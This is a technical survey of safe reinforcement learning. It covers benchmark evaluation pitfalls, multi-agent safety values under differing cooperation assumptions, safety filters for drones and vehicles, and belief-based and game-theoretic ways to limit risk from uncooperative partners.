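Suppose one method earns a reward of 80 at a cost of 24, and another earns 70 at a cost of 10, both with a limit of 25. The second method may have a better critic, or it may only be acting as if the limit were stricter. Running the first method with a limit of 10 would help distinguish these explanations. If it also earns 70, lowering the limit works as well as the second method's caution. Comparing rewards at equal cost, over several limits, removes the effect of a constant bias.

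Testing at a single limit can also give a misleading ranking. McCarthy and colleagues compared ORAC and WCSAC on a button-pressing task, with two cost critics each. ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC when the constraint covered the worst half of outcomes (15.3 versus 13.8), but less when it covered the worst quarter (9.8 versus 11.8). Neither ranking is certain, because there were only four runs per setting and results varied widely between them.

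An agent may have a low safety cost only because it does very little. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests a driving agent that receives extra reward from a model that interprets images. On the hardest roads, this reward cut the rate of catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the agent's episodes had zero cost and very low reward, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary Lagrangian agent, so some of the improvement may come from passivity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) handles this problem well in one experiment by reporting reductions in violations of 87% and 83% against the two baselines that consistently solved the task, and noting separately that the other baselines had few violations but never solved it.

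*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels each, for 24 cases in total. A method wins a case if it earns the most reward among those that stay within the cost limit. The standard Lagrangian method stayed within the limit in 96% of cases but won only two. P3O, which increases its penalty as violations continue, won eight but stayed within the limit in only 71% of cases.

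Violations during training also matter, especially for an agent that learns in the real world. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) criticizes benchmarks for largely ignoring them and proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost. This measure distinguishes a robot that brushes a hazard 20 separate times from one that drives through it for 20 steps in a row. The paper also warns that an agent may learn to end episodes early, which lowers its total cost without making it safer.

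Results also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. Tomilin and colleagues ran every method with 20 seeds on their easiest tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side. This fell to about 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and further seeds helped little. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds. By that standard, the 2% difference in reward between USC and the conservative critic on CarGoal2, measured over five runs, is far too small to rank them.

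Tuning can matter more than the seed. In a task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues reduced a setting that limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a method that had previously beaten them. That setting has nothing to do with safety, so a new critic can appear better because its designers tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with.

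## How assumptions about other agents change the safety value

Whether a state is safe often depends on what other agents will do. A gap that is ample when two drivers both brake may be far too short if one doesn't. Any learned margin value therefore includes an assumption about other agents, even if nobody chose it, because the value depends on how those agents behaved in the critic's training data.

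### Team, fixed-policy and worst-case values

Let a be the agent's own action, b the actions of all the other agents, and s′ the state that follows. As before, l(s) is the present distance from failure. Three margin values for the same state differ only in how they treat b:

V_team(s) = min{ l(s), max over a and b of V_team(s′) }

V_fixed(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V_fixed(s′) }, where b = μ(s)

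V_worst(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over b of V_worst(s′) }

V_team is the safety value if all agents act together to avoid failure. V_fixed is the value if the others follow a known policy μ, and V_worst is the value if they do whatever brings the system closest to failure. Li and colleagues' 2023 work on worst-case disturbances uses recursions of this kind for a given opponent policy and for the worst possible opponent.

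The three values always have the same order:

V_team ≥ V_fixed ≥ V_worst

The proof starts all three recursions from l. For any estimate of the next state's value, the maximum over a and b is at least the maximum over a when b = μ(s), which is at least the maximum over a when b is as harmful as possible. The three estimates are therefore in the right order after one update. Raising the estimate of the next state's value never lowers the result of an update, so later updates preserve the order, and it also holds in the limit.

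The proof requires all three values to use the same state, the same dynamics and the same set of possible actions for the others. V_fixed also requires the agent to know μ, which V_worst doesn't because it assumes the others choose after seeing the agent's action. A policy that achieves V_worst therefore guarantees at least that margin whatever the others do.

V_team rests on the strongest assumption about information, which is that a single planner sees the whole state and chooses every action. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. A joint planner would always choose a matching pair, and a robot that knows the other keeps right can also match it. But if the robots can't communicate and each picks a side at random, they collide half the time. A real team can therefore do worse than V_fixed.

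### Two vehicles approaching head-on

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical driving rules. The distance between two cars approaching each other in one lane is safe if both can brake to a stop without colliding. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of these rules, describes responsibility for avoiding such a crash as shared.

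In a simplified version, both vehicles travel at 10 meters per second and can only brake. The agent's vehicle brakes at 5 meters per second each second, and the other at 5c, where c is its degree of cooperation. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, which gives 10 meters for the agent and 10/c for the other. Together they need a gap of

10 + 10/c meters

| c | Other vehicle's stopping distance | Gap needed | Margin at a gap of 35 meters |
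|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 20 m | +15 m |
| 0.5 | 20 m | 30 m | +5 m |
| 0.25 | 40 m | 50 m | −15 m |
| 0 | Never stops | No finite gap | Negative |

The first row gives the team value, and the next two give fixed-policy values for drivers who brake more gently. At c = 0 the other driver ignores the danger, so the value is negative at every distance. The worst-case value is also negative at every distance, because a hostile driver could accelerate.

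The 2017 rules also allow for a response time during which each car may still be speeding up. If both drivers take half a second to respond and accelerate at 2 meters per second squared during that time, each car covers 5.25 meters and reaches 11 meters per second before it brakes. The gap needed at c = 1 rises from 20 to 34.7 meters, almost all of the 35 meters available.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for the extreme worst case. For example, a driver who assumes that the car ahead could stop instantly has to treat every moving car as parked. The paper proposes that regulators set the braking rates that road users may assume of one another. The worst case then covers only reasonable behavior, and drivers who stay within those limits can rely on that assumption.

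### Doubts about behavior and doubts about the estimate

A low margin estimate can come from assuming that others will help little or from allowing for errors in the critic. The two kinds of caution add up:

V_actual − estimate = (V_actual − V_assumed) + (V_assumed − estimate)

Here V_actual is the true margin given how the others behave, and V_assumed is the exact margin under the agent's assumption about them. Suppose the vehicles are 35 meters apart and the other driver has c = 0.5, so the true margin is +5 meters. An agent that assumes c = 0.25 calculates −15. If it subtracts another 4 meters in case its critic is wrong, its estimate is −19. Of the 24 meters of caution, 20 come from the assumption and 4 from the allowance for error. A more accurate critic would reduce only the allowance for error. To reduce the other 20 meters, the agent needs evidence about how the other driver behaves.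 Methods that adapt to several degrees of cooperation try to use this evidence.

A critic that estimates the team value exactly can still be dangerously optimistic. At a gap of 25 meters, the team value is +5, but the true margin with a driver at c = 0.5 is −5. More training with fully cooperative partners would not reveal the problem, and neither would a group of critics that had all learned from those partners.

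A pessimistic assumption can also hide errors in the critic. If the agent assumes c = 0.25 at 35 meters and its critic overestimates the margin by 10, the estimate is −5 instead of −15. That is still below the true margin of +5 for drivers at c = 0.5. Tests with those drivers would not reveal the error, but it would matter once designers relaxed the assumption.

### Training together and acting separately

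Most learning methods for teams of agents use *centralized training with decentralized execution*. As *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes it, the critics train on information from all the agents, but after training each agent chooses its actions from its own observations alone. In a warehouse with ten robots, for instance, the safety critic could learn from the positions and actions of all ten, but each robot would later carry only its own policy. The critic needs this joint information because the danger of one robot's action depends on what the others do, and their policies keep changing during training. *Distilling Safety Filters* adds a central safety filter that protects the agents while they explore and also serves as a teacher, so that the final policies can work without a filter.

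A shared safety value is a single number for the whole team. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that agents can learn from a shared constraint how much they violated it, but not how each should change. It therefore traces the violation back through a differentiable model of the dynamics and assigns each agent its share of the violation. Joint critics also become harder to train as teams grow. According to *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), the training effort grows at least with the square of the number of agents.

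Centralized training also doesn't ensure safety early on. In six environments, *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) found that competing learned methods could not guarantee safety before their networks converged. Its own method, which projects actions onto a safe set, stayed safe throughout.

### An equilibrium between safe policies

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, proved which outcomes a team can reach by learning a shared margin value one agent at a time. Finding the safest joint action directly is impractical for large teams, since even five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations. Their method lets each agent in turn choose its safest action while the others' choices stay fixed, which takes 50 evaluations in this example.

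An agent can always keep its old action, so no update lowers the shared margin. The margin also cannot exceed the true team value, so it converges. No agent can then raise it by changing only its own policy, so the result is a *Nash equilibrium*.

Learning may reach an equilibrium that is not the best one. Suppose the two robots in the corridor have a margin of 0.5 if both keep right, −0.1 if both keep left, where a post reduces the margin, and −1 if they choose differently. If both start on the left, neither can improve the margin alone, so the learned value stays at −0.1 although the team value is 0.5. The learned value is also lower than V_fixed with a partner who keeps right, so the ordering proved above applies only to exact values. Li and Azizan treat such states as unsafe and pursue no reward there, so the error is at least on the cautious side.

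Each agent also has a second policy for the task. Where the shared margin is at least zero, the agent maximizes team reward using only actions that keep the next state's margin at least zero, given what the others are doing. This process converges to a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent acting alone can increase the reward without breaking the shared safety condition. This equilibrium can also be inefficient. Suppose two robots are safe as long as their speeds add up to at most 3, and the team earns 1 for each unit of the first robot's speed and 2 for each unit of the second's. If the first robot moves at speed 3 and the second stays still, the first would lose reward by slowing down alone, and the second cannot safely speed up. The team earns 3, though it could earn 6 if the second robot moved at speed 3 and the first stayed still.

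The proofs assume predictable dynamics and exact updates. The neural version, multi-agent dual actor-critic, trains two safety critics and uses the lower of their margins. Li and Azizan tested it on three simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among two to four agents. They ran six setups with five seeds each. The method generally earned much more reward than two earlier safe methods and had fewer violations, though one of them, MAPPO-Lagrangian, was about as safe on the running robot HalfCheetah. The agents are parts of one body and always train together, so the experiments don't show what happens with an uncooperative partner.

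### When every pair is safe but the group is not

Safety values for pairs of agents are much easier to compute than a value for the whole group, but they can miss conflicts. Suppose three vehicles on a single-lane road must stay at least 5 meters apart. The rear and middle vehicles drive in the same direction, and the front vehicle drives toward them, all at 10 meters per second. The middle vehicle starts 10 meters ahead of the rear one and 27 meters from the front one. The rear vehicle has weak brakes and needs 20 meters to stop, while the others need 10.

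Each pair is safe if one ignores the third vehicle:

- The middle and front vehicles can stop 7 meters apart.
- The rear and front vehicles can also stop 7 meters apart.
- The middle vehicle can stay clear of the rear one by driving on.

With all three vehicles on the road, the rear and front vehicles can stop no more than 7 meters apart, and the middle vehicle needs 5 meters of clearance from each. It must travel at least 15 meters to avoid the rear vehicle and at most 12 to avoid the front one. It can therefore avoid either vehicle alone, but no action avoids both.

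Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids this conflict among its rules for following other cars. Each rule only limits how fast a car may accelerate, so a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* notes that this reasoning would not hold if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind.

In reachability analysis, a "leaky corner" is a region where pairwise safe sets overlap but no jointly safe action exists. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) presents Layered Safe MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning), which combines learned policies with computed pairwise values to keep agents out of these regions.

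### A cooperative filter and a worst-case filter

Choi and colleagues compute both V_team and V_worst for a pair of vehicles from their equations of motion. Subtracting the required separation gives a margin B, and a safety filter then requires

rate of change of B ≥ −kB

where k is a positive constant. With k = 0.2 per second, a margin of 15 meters may shrink by at most 3 meters per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all.

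The cooperative filter uses V_team. Both agents solve for the pair of actions that meets the condition with the smallest total squared change to the actions their policies proposed, and each carries out its own action from the pair. If two cars need 4 units of braking between them and their brakes have equal effect, the filter assigns 2 to each. The solutions match only if both agents know both proposed actions. If the other car isn't running the filter, only half of the braking happens. The worst-case filter uses V_worst and changes only the agent's own action, which must meet the condition whatever the other agent does.

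An agent is considered free of conflicts when V_team meets the required separation for every neighbor and V_worst falls short of it for at most one. The agent can cooperate with that one neighbor while the others avoid the agent. The published proof has a gap because it relies on the neighbors to do the avoiding, while V_worst is defined with the agent doing so. These roles are interchangeable for two identical drones but may not be for aircraft at different speeds. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that the neighbors' maneuvers could conflict with one another.

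Checking this condition for every pair takes a lot of computation, so the method uses a distance instead, called the potential conflict range. Beyond this range, V_worst should always meet the required separation. For the drones, the range is 1 meter and the required separation is 0.5 meters. This range is too short at the drones' top speed of 1 meter per second. Two drones flying straight at each other at that speed from 1.5 meters apart cannot stay 0.5 meters apart, even if both brake and swerve as hard as they can. However, the range affects only the training penalty, and the filter still uses the computed margin.

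The complete method has three layers:

1. During training, the agent pays a penalty when more than one neighbor is within the conflict range and approaching.
2. In operation, the agent selects the neighbor with the lowest margin.
3. The cooperative filter adjusts the agent's action with respect to that neighbor only.

Training begins without the filter or the penalty. Both take effect halfway through, and the required separation grows from zero to its full value. Without this gradual start, the conservative filter can keep agents from exploring enough to learn the task.

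### Results with drones and air taxis

In a simulation with eight drones, twice as many as in training, Layered Safe MARL reached every goal without a near-collision. DG-PPO also reached every goal, but drones were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data. A hand-designed filter reached 93% of goals, and drones were too close in 8.8% of the data. Part of Layered Safe MARL's advantage over DG-PPO comes from using a model of the drones' dynamics, whereas DG-PPO learns its safety function without one.

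Training with the filter also shortened the flight in a test where three real drones had to pass through two shared waypoints. Drones using a policy trained with the filter finished in 13 seconds. With a policy trained without it, the run took 25 seconds because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint while others were passing, and that drone had to go around again.

Choi and colleagues then simulated air taxis over the San Francisco Bay Area. These aircraft cannot stop in the air, and they accelerate and brake so weakly that they often have to turn to avoid each other. The table shows results over 25 episodes per method, with eight aircraft merging into one corridor or 16 crossing at an intersection. Near-collisions are given as a share of the recorded data.

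| Training method | Travel time, merging | Near-collisions, merging | Travel time, crossing | Near-collisions, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios and had the fewest near-collisions when merging. At the crossing, it was a third faster than the policy trained without either protection, but only marginally safer. Adding the filter without the penalty more than doubled near-collisions at the crossing, so a filter that handles one neighbor at a time is not enough in dense traffic.

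The penalty can also be too strict. In a simulation with six drones, drones using the proposed method had several neighbors within the conflict range in 15.1% of the data and reached an average of 2.42 of three waypoints. With a variant that used different training settings, this happened in 6.9% of the data, but the drones reached an average of 1.74 waypoints.

### Zero violations with separate policies

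Some teams must never violate a constraint, which causes trouble for the Lagrangian method. With a cost limit of zero, the total violation can never be below the limit, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. In Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, the multiplier gives way to a budget z for the task cost, which here measures poor task performance rather than danger. The policy takes z as an input and minimizes

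max{ −(lowest margin of any agent), task cost − z }

A large budget makes the second term small, so the policy concentrates on safety, while a small budget makes it concentrate on the task. The best choice is the smallest budget at which every agent's margin is at least zero. Since z is added to the objective instead of multiplying a cost, a large z doesn't magnify the training updates as a large λ does.

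Def-MARL trains a shared critic for the task cost and a margin critic that uses only an agent's local observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that each agent can find the smallest budget that keeps its own margin safe, and that the team should then use the largest of these. If one drone needs a budget of 3 and another needs 5, both should use 5. The agents need to communicate to find the largest budget, but in simulation they did about as well when each used its own budget.

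The proof assumes exact values, so to allow for errors, Def-MARL requires a predicted margin of at least ξ instead of zero. In a task where three agents had to form a line, this gave the following results.

| Required margin ξ | Agents that stayed safe | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

Achieving full safety in this test raised the task cost by about a quarter. The agents made the same assumptions about one another in every row, so the whole increase comes from caution about the critic.

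With the same settings across eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed about as well as the most aggressive ones. Memory limits restricted training to at most 16 agents, but a policy trained with eight also controlled 512 at the same density. In that test 99.5% of the agents stayed safe, which leaves two or three unsafe agents in an average run.

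Zhang and colleagues also tested real drones against planners that use model predictive control. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals, starting from 16 different arrangements. Def-MARL succeeded every time. A central planner succeeded in 87.5% of runs when it received a goal for each drone in advance. Without assigned goals it never succeeded, because some drones stayed behind. Separate planners with assigned goals succeeded in 62.5% of runs. Each predicted that the other drones would keep their current velocity, which is equivalent to assuming a fixed policy μ that the others did not follow. In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view. Def-MARL kept both drones safe in all 16 runs, and the separate planners did so in only 7.

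## Adjusting caution to how far other agents cooperate

An agent that assumes too much cooperation may collide with a partner who makes a mistake, but assuming too little may leave it standing still among partners who would have made way. Suppose a warehouse robot shares a crossing with a forklift whose driver normally gives way. The forklift travels at 3 meters per second and can stop within 1.5 meters. With a team value, the robot enters the crossing whenever the forklift still has 1.5 meters to brake. With a worst-case value, it waits until the forklift, even at full speed, could not reach the crossing before the robot has cleared it, so on a busy day it may hardly cross at all. Any compromise between the two values is hardest to get right when a driver who has given way many times fails to do so.

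Many learning methods tend to assume that other agents will cooperate. For example, the shared margin value that Li and Azizan use is accurate only while all agents follow their joint policy. According to *Operating-Regime Evaluation of Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sensor-Networked Safe Formation Control* (2026), many safe multi-agent methods assume well-meaning partners or random disturbances and leave out "Byzantine" agents, which deliberately send false information. The paper adds that a safety filter may become too conservative when it acts on corrupted information, so a hostile partner can stop a cautious agent without coming near it.

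### One bound for several degrees of cooperation

The simplest compromise is for agents that trained together to keep a single margin value but act on a lower, conservative approximation of the one they learned. If the approximation is low enough, it stays below the true margin even when partners help less than they did in training.

The bound holds for every partner in a range only if it is no higher than the margin with the least cooperative one. A driver who brakes half as hard as possible needs 3 meters to stop instead of 1.5, so a bound that covers such drivers makes the robot leave 3 meters for everyone, including drivers who brake as hard as possible. A fixed bound can therefore hold across several degrees of cooperation, but it can't be used to determine how cooperative a particular driver is.

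Subtracting a constant from the team value is a poor way to build this bound. At 3 meters per second, the half-hearted driver needs 1.5 meters more to stop than the helpful one. At 6 meters per second, the half-hearted driver needs 12 meters and the helpful one 6, a difference of 6 meters. A constant of 1.5 meters is too small at the higher speed, and a constant of 6 meters wastes space at the lower one.

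A fixed bound has the advantage that the robot doesn't have to detect a change in a driver's behavior. If a reliable driver brakes at half strength one day, the robot has already left enough room. But a driver who doesn't brake at all is outside the range the bound covers, so the value function still classifies the crossing as safe while the forklift approaches at full speed.

### Training against slightly worse partners

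Minimax training gives an agent practice with partners who behave worse than expected. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, introduced an early version for neural networks, called M3DDPG. It extends MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent trains a critic that sees every agent's actions. M3DDPG changes what this critic learns. With a for the agent's own action and b for everyone else's,

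Q(s, a, b) = r + γ E[min over b′ of Q(s′, a′, b′)]

where a′ comes from the agent's own policy. The critic thus predicts reward on the assumption that from the next step onward the others do whatever hurts this agent most.

Finding the worst b′ exactly is too expensive when actions are continuous, so M3DDPG approximates it with a single step. It takes the actions that the others' policies would choose and moves them a short distance in the direction that lowers Q fastest:

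b′ − α g/|g|

Here g is the slope of Q with respect to the others' actions, and α sets the step size. At α = 0 the algorithm is ordinary MADDPG. A small α adds little protection, while a large one makes the approximation unreliable and can prevent the agents from learning. Li and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They found that adding a smaller perturbation for teammates improved the policies further, although they had expected to need one only for opponents.

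M3DDPG was tested in four simple simulated games that combine teamwork with competition, such as a chase in which three slow predators pursue faster prey. In all four, the team did best when it used M3DDPG against a MADDPG opponent and worst when it used MADDPG against an M3DDPG opponent. In a harsher test, the trained team stayed fixed while a new opponent learned from scratch to minimize the team's reward. The M3DDPG teams kept more of their reward than the MADDPG teams in every game. This test shows resistance to a new opponent, but because the teammates' behavior never changed, it doesn't show what happens when a partner stops helping.

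A single small step cannot represent such a partner. One version of M3DDPG makes the step proportional to the size of the other agent's action. For the forklift driver, who brakes at 3 meters per second squared, α = 0.1 weakens the braking to 2.7 and lengthens the stopping distance from 1.5 to 1.67 meters, so the robot learns to allow for another 17 centimeters. This version does not perturb an action of zero, so the robot would not prepare for a coasting driver who suddenly accelerates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents explore only locally worst behavior and may do badly against very different strategies.

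*ROMAX*, by Sun, Kim and How (2021), searches for the worst way the other agents might update their policies, which suits partners that are still learning. It replaces the hard minimization over a neural network with a convex relaxation that is easier to solve.

Both algorithms protect an agent's reward, but neither enforces a safety limit. The same step would also work on a margin critic, where it would approximate the inner minimum of the worst-case value. The resulting estimate would lie between the fixed-policy value and the worst-case value, depending on α. Like a fixed bound, it would not adjust to the partner's behavior during the task.

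### Inferring what the other agent is likely to do

A robot that watches its partner can be cautious at first and less cautious later. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in its safety value. The robot assigns a probability to each of several *types* of person, each with a known set of possible actions, and updates these probabilities after every observation. The safety calculation guards against the worst action that any sufficiently probable type could take, with the threshold set at 0.2 in the experiments.

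Their main example is a self-driving car that meets someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Along one axis, a pedestrian can move at −2 to 2 meters per second and a rider at −8 to 0. While both types are plausible, the car has to allow for any velocity from −8 to 2. Once the probability of a rider falls below 0.2, the range shrinks to −2 to 2, so the farthest the person could move in the negative direction in one second falls from 8 meters to 2.

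The margin value depends on the physical state x and the probabilities p together:

V(x, p) = min{ l(x), max over a of min over plausible b of V(x′, p′) }

The calculation includes the next probabilities p′, so the robot plans for what it may soon learn. A filter that used only the current probabilities would treat them as permanent. The robot never permanently discards a type, because any type whose probability rises back above 0.2 counts again immediately. The car can also act to gain information, since its movements affect what the person does. In one simulated run, an adversarial person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type. The car turned left, which prompted the person to make a movement that revealed they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the right.

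If the threshold were zero, every type would always count, so the value would be the usual worst case over all types. At 0.2, safety depends on the person never taking an action that only improbable types could take, a condition Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*.

The method was first tested on a simplified crossing with five variables, small enough to compute the values accurately on a grid. When the hypothesis held, the belief-based policy had no failures in 1,000 trials and took 4.7 seconds on average. A policy that always guarded against both types was equally safe but took 6.3 seconds. A policy that guarded against only the most probable type took 4.5 seconds and failed in 11% of trials. When the person could also take actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05, the belief-based policy failed in 3.3% of trials, while the policy that guarded against both types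 still never failed.

The full version has 18 variables and needs neural networks. The table shows the share of 1,000 trials that ended in a collision or off the road. The figures in parentheses also include trials in which the car ran out of time.

| Behavior of the person crossing | Trusts the most probable type | Guards against all types | Belief-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that obeys the inference hypothesis | 40.7% (40.7%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
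| Adversary that may break it | 62.5% (62.5%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 5.2% (5.2%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Ordinary person heading for a goal, with some noise | 10.3% (10.3%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

With the ordinary person, the car that guarded against all types failed to finish safely in more than half of the trials, while the belief-based car almost always succeeded. The adversary in the second row may do things that the belief-based car has provisionally ruled out, so this is the closest the experiment comes to a partner who stops cooperating. The belief-based car failed more than six times as often with the adversary as with the ordinary person, and over four times as often as the car that guarded against all types.

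The column for guarding against all types also shows that a policy designed for the worst case isn't guaranteed to be safe then if a network has to learn it. That policy failed in 22.3% of trials against an adversary with *fewer* options than the one in the second row. Either the learned policy had weaknesses that one adversary exploited better than the other, or some trials started in positions that no policy could make safe.

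### How a good record can delay the alarm

In the forklift example, suppose the two types are drivers who give way and drivers who don't, and that both are equally likely at the start. The robot observes the forklift ten times per second. Each time, seeing it slow down is three times as likely if the driver gives way, and seeing it keep its speed is three times as likely if the driver doesn't.

After two observations of slowing, the odds are 9 to 1 that the driver gives way. The other type has a probability of 0.1, so the robot ignores it. If the driver then stops slowing, a single observation brings the odds back to 3 to 1 and the other type's probability to 0.25, and the robot accounts for that type again. After ten observations of slowing, however, the odds are 59,049 to 1, and it takes nine contrary observations, or 0.9 seconds, to bring the other type's probability back above 0.2.

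If the robot travels at 2 meters per second and needs 1 meter to stop, it has to be at least 1.2 meters from the crossing when the driver's behavior changes after the short record, but 2.8 meters after the long one. So the longer the driver has been reliable, the earlier the robot reaches the point where it can no longer stop in time if the driver changes behavior. The belief-based value doesn't correct for this, because its guarantee assumes that the driver cannot act like the improbable type until that type's probability has risen.

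The delay arises because the update treats a person's type as fixed, as it does in the crossing experiments. Setting a minimum probability for each type would limit the delay. If the robot never let the probability that a driver is the type who doesn't give way fall below 0.05, two contrary observations would be enough regardless of the driver's earlier behavior, and the required distance would be 1.4 meters. However, the robot would never relax its caution if the threshold for doing so were at or below that minimum.

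### Certifying a filter where its inferences are reliable

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) addresses the errors that the inference hypothesis rules out. It starts with the same 18-variable crossing, where a belief-based safety filter kept 94.3% of 1,000 trials safe, compared with 77.7% for a filter that uses only physical positions and speeds. The reported completion rates are 99.8% and 37.6%, respectively. These match the first row of the 2023 table almost exactly if trials that end in a collision still count as completed. Counting only trials that finished safely gives about 94% and 15%.

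Hu then certifies the filter by simulation, using the conformal method that Lin and Bansal developed for learned safe sets. Of 20,000 runs against a fixed adversary, each starting from a random state in the predicted safe set, 438 were unsafe. That is enough to certify 97.34% safety over ten seconds, with a one in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong.

Most of the failures happened because the robot's inference was wrong. It was wrong in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 (about 0.5%) were unsafe. A designer could raise the certified level by requiring a larger margin everywhere. Changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 raised it to 98.7%, but this also excludes many states in which the inference works well.

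The proposed alternative, the Joint Inference-Safety Test (JIST), excludes only the states where the inference is likely to fail. A separate network, trained on a million simulated starting states, predicts whether the person's actions will stay within the robot's range of plausible actions. The filter operates only if the network predicts that they will and the predicted margin is large enough. With the margin threshold still at 0.1, JIST had 107 unsafe runs out of 20,000, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. At equal certified safety, JIST rejected far fewer starting states than the method that only raises the margin threshold. When JIST rejects a state, the system can hand control to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter.

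Incorrect inference still accounted for 101 of the 107 failures, so the prediction network doesn't catch every case. It also checks at the beginning of the interaction, so a forklift driver who looks predictable at first and changes five seconds later has already passed. Hu notes that the robot can repeat the check during the interaction, which would help if the network detected the change in time. However, the certificate covers only random starting states, like Lin and Bansal's guarantee.

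The certificate also applies to only one fixed adversary. Hu expects a less aggressive person to cause no more failures than this adversary, which is plausible but unproved. The certificate further assumes that the actions of the robot and the person don't change the distribution of trajectories, which is hard to accept for a method designed to influence the person. Where inference is poor, Hu recommends falling back on a conservative filter that ignores beliefs, but this would bring back the physical-space filter's low completion rates in those encounters.

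### Risking only what cooperation has earned

Game theory offers another way to trust a partner while limiting possible losses. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies repeated games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 0.75 per round if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 1. A player who always defects is sure of at least 0.25 per round, and no strategy guarantees more.

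Safety here means a guaranteed payoff. A strategy is *ε-safe* if its expected payoff is at most ε below the guaranteed level, whatever the other player does. Roman and colleagues call ε the *risk capital*. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 0.25, so an agent with a risk capital of 0.05 can cooperate with a probability of up to 0.2 and stay ε-safe.

Suppose the partner starts with a zero probability of cooperating, then in each round copies the agent's probability from the previous round. The agent stakes as much of its capital as it can.

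| Round | Capital before | Agent cooperates with probability | Partner cooperates with probability | Agent's expected payoff | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The capital triples every two rounds, and by the fifth round the agent has enough to cooperate with certainty. Starting with a fiftieth of the capital, 0.001, would delay this by only eight rounds. If the partner had never responded, the agent would have lost 0.05 in total and then defected for good. Roman and colleagues prove more generally that an ε-safe agent has to give up some of the gains from cooperation, but that the loss is confined to the early rounds and, beyond a certain point, doesn't grow with the length of the game.

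The ARCTIC algorithm chooses the best response to a mixture of two beliefs. It gives weight ε to the belief that the partner rewards cooperation and weight 1 − ε to the belief that the partner is an adversary. After each round, ε changes by the difference between the expected payoff and the guaranteed level, but ε cannot exceed 1. The next table shows average scores over 100 rounds for neural network agents that played against a copy of themselves or against an adversary. It includes the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and is easier to sustain. The guaranteed score is 25 in both games.

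| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, copy | Prisoner's Dilemma, adversary | Stag Hunt, copy | Stag Hunt, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agent | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Agent that expects cooperation to be rewarded | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

In the Stag Hunt, the initial capital raised ARCTIC's score with its copy from 27.0 to 73.4 and lowered its score against the adversary by only 0.25. Without initial capital, two cautious copies have little reason to cooperate first, and they earned barely more than the guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC scored well below the 75 points that full cooperation would earn, even with initial capital.

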